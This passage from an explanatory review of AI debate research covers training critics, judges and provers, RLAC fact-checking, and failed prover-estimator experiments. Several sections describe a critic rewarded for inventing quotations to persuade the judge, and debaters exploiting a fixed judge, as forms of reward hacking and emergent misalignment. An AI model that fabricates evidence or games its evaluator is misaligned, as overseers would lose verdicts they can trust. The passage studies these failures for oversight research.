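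Kenton and colleagues suggest that a developer could sometimes run the full debate after training to catch bad behavior in actual use. This check would also be useless if the critic could persuade the judge to reject almost anything.

The same model plays both proposer and critic, so behavior it learns as the critic may carry over to other roles. One of the team's main reasons for training with debate is to prevent emergent misalignment, in which bad behavior that training accidentally rewards spreads to other situations. Rewarding the critic for inventing quotations seems to be such an accident. The math scores don't measure whether the model also became less honest elsewhere.

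Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, give a theoretical reason to worry about bad verdicts. In their model, the debaters don't know how the judge decides and have to learn it from one verdict per question, without seeing the right answers. For every constant *d* greater than 1, they construct a problem on which the best learner makes at most *d* mistakes if all verdicts are correct, but every learner can be forced to make a number of mistakes at least proportional to *d* × *k* if *k* verdicts are wrong.

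When a learner sees the labels directly, *k* wrong labels can cause as few as about *k* mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly. With debate, if *d* is 20 and 1% of the verdicts are wrong, the proposer could be wrong on about 20% of questions, ignoring a constant factor. Lechner and colleagues also construct cases where opposing debaters can't learn the right answers at all, but cooperating ones can after a fixed number of mistakes. These are worst cases, and the proofs don't show how often real tasks resemble them.

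### Whether the critic has to learn

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues used a fixed critic and got results no better than without one. They conclude that the critic has to train along with the proposer. But Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, who used best-of-*n*, found that an unchanged critic provided nearly all of the benefit. Full training may give the proposer time to get past a fixed critic, but the tasks and models also differed, and Kenton and colleagues give few details of these runs.

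The researchers also tested what limits the critic by training it on fixed solutions with an answer key. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could therefore learn to recognize wrong solutions but had trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that its verdicts were too hard to change.

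### Paying only for confirmed flaws

A developer can reward the critic for being right if something other than the judge can check its claims. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote short biographies and a critic picked out one fact that was likely to be wrong. An external checker compared that fact with Wikipedia. If the fact was wrong, the critic received a reward of 1 and the writer received 0; otherwise, the rewards were reversed. The critic therefore received nothing for inventing a flaw, however convincing it sounded.

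Training the writer with a critic raised the share of correct facts in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact during training instead gave 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. The method also improved code, where the critic proposed a test that the program might fail. Wu and colleagues found that a critic that kept learning worked better than a fixed one, as in the math experiment.

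This would suit the office manager well, since a program can run the critic's counterexample. It doesn't help with disputes over whether a long argument is sound or a research plan is sensible. On mixed tasks, a developer could send the checkable objections to a program and leave the rest to the judge.

### Training the judge as well

The judge could also learn to resist bad arguments. A 2026 experiment tested this with a new version of the 2018 pixel game. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only four of an image's 36 squares. In consultancy, one player named what the image showed and chose all four squares. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four. The players searched for the moves that would work best on the current judge rather than learning, and the experimenters could make this search stronger or weaker.

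The first judge was trained on randomly chosen squares and then stayed fixed. As the consultant's search got stronger, the judge named the right class less often, by 3 to 23 percentage points depending on the set of images. In debate, its accuracy barely changed. With the strongest search, debate was 5 to 23 points more accurate than consultancy, but it never beat averaging the judge's predictions over random squares by more than 3 points. The opponent seems to have stopped the first player from exploiting the judge, but it doesn't seem to have added much information.

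The second judge trained on the squares that the players chose, using the true labels. When it could also see the player's claim, consultancy reached 94.4% on handwritten digits, and the best version of debate reached 94.1%. The judge had learned to accept the claim most of the time, but to reject it often enough that lying didn't help the player. With a judge trained on how consultants behave, adding an opponent made no meaningful difference.

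In another failed attempt, the experimenters trained the judge only to say whether the player's claim was correct. In most versions, the player ended up naming the right digit about 10% of the time, no better than chance, while the judge's errors kept falling. This is possible because a judge can be very accurate by rejecting claims that are nearly always wrong. Wells and colleagues saw the opposite pattern, with answers improving while verdicts got worse, so a developer has to measure both.

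Nobody in the image game can explain anything to the judge, so the game leaves out most of what makes language debates useful. An opponent might matter more when the judge needs help following an argument. Training the judge also requires true labels, as it did for Kirchner and colleagues.

### Trying to train prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models to play prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to defeat obfuscated arguments. The prover broke its answer to a question about a QuALITY story into subclaims, the estimator gave each one a probability, and a larger model checked the claims at the end. Both players began as copies of a Llama model with only one billion parameters.

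In every round, the estimator trained to bring its probabilities closer to the checker's verdicts, and in every fifth round the prover trained to earn more reward. Neither learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors fluctuated without a clear trend. The prover's average reward remained mostly negative, and its behavior hardly differed from the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds.

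A sample debate shows part of the problem. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, so judging them correctly would not help settle it. The estimator also gave probabilities near 50%, even though it had the story.

Guan and Hou argue that training may not find honest play even when it is the best strategy in theory. This warning is fair, especially since the theory guarantees an honest prover only a very small reward. But their experiment is weak evidence about the method itself. The prover barely changed, so it never really responded to the incentives, and the models seemed too weak to break down a claim sensibly. They say the failure isn't merely a matter of scale, yet they list small models and short debates among the likely causes. They also didn't test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

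For another attempt, they plan to make each part work separately before combining them. They would first make sure the checker gives consistent verdicts, then collect subclaims that follow sensibly from the main claim, and train the estimator on those until its probabilities are reliable. The prover would train against this fixed estimator at first, and the two would learn together only later.
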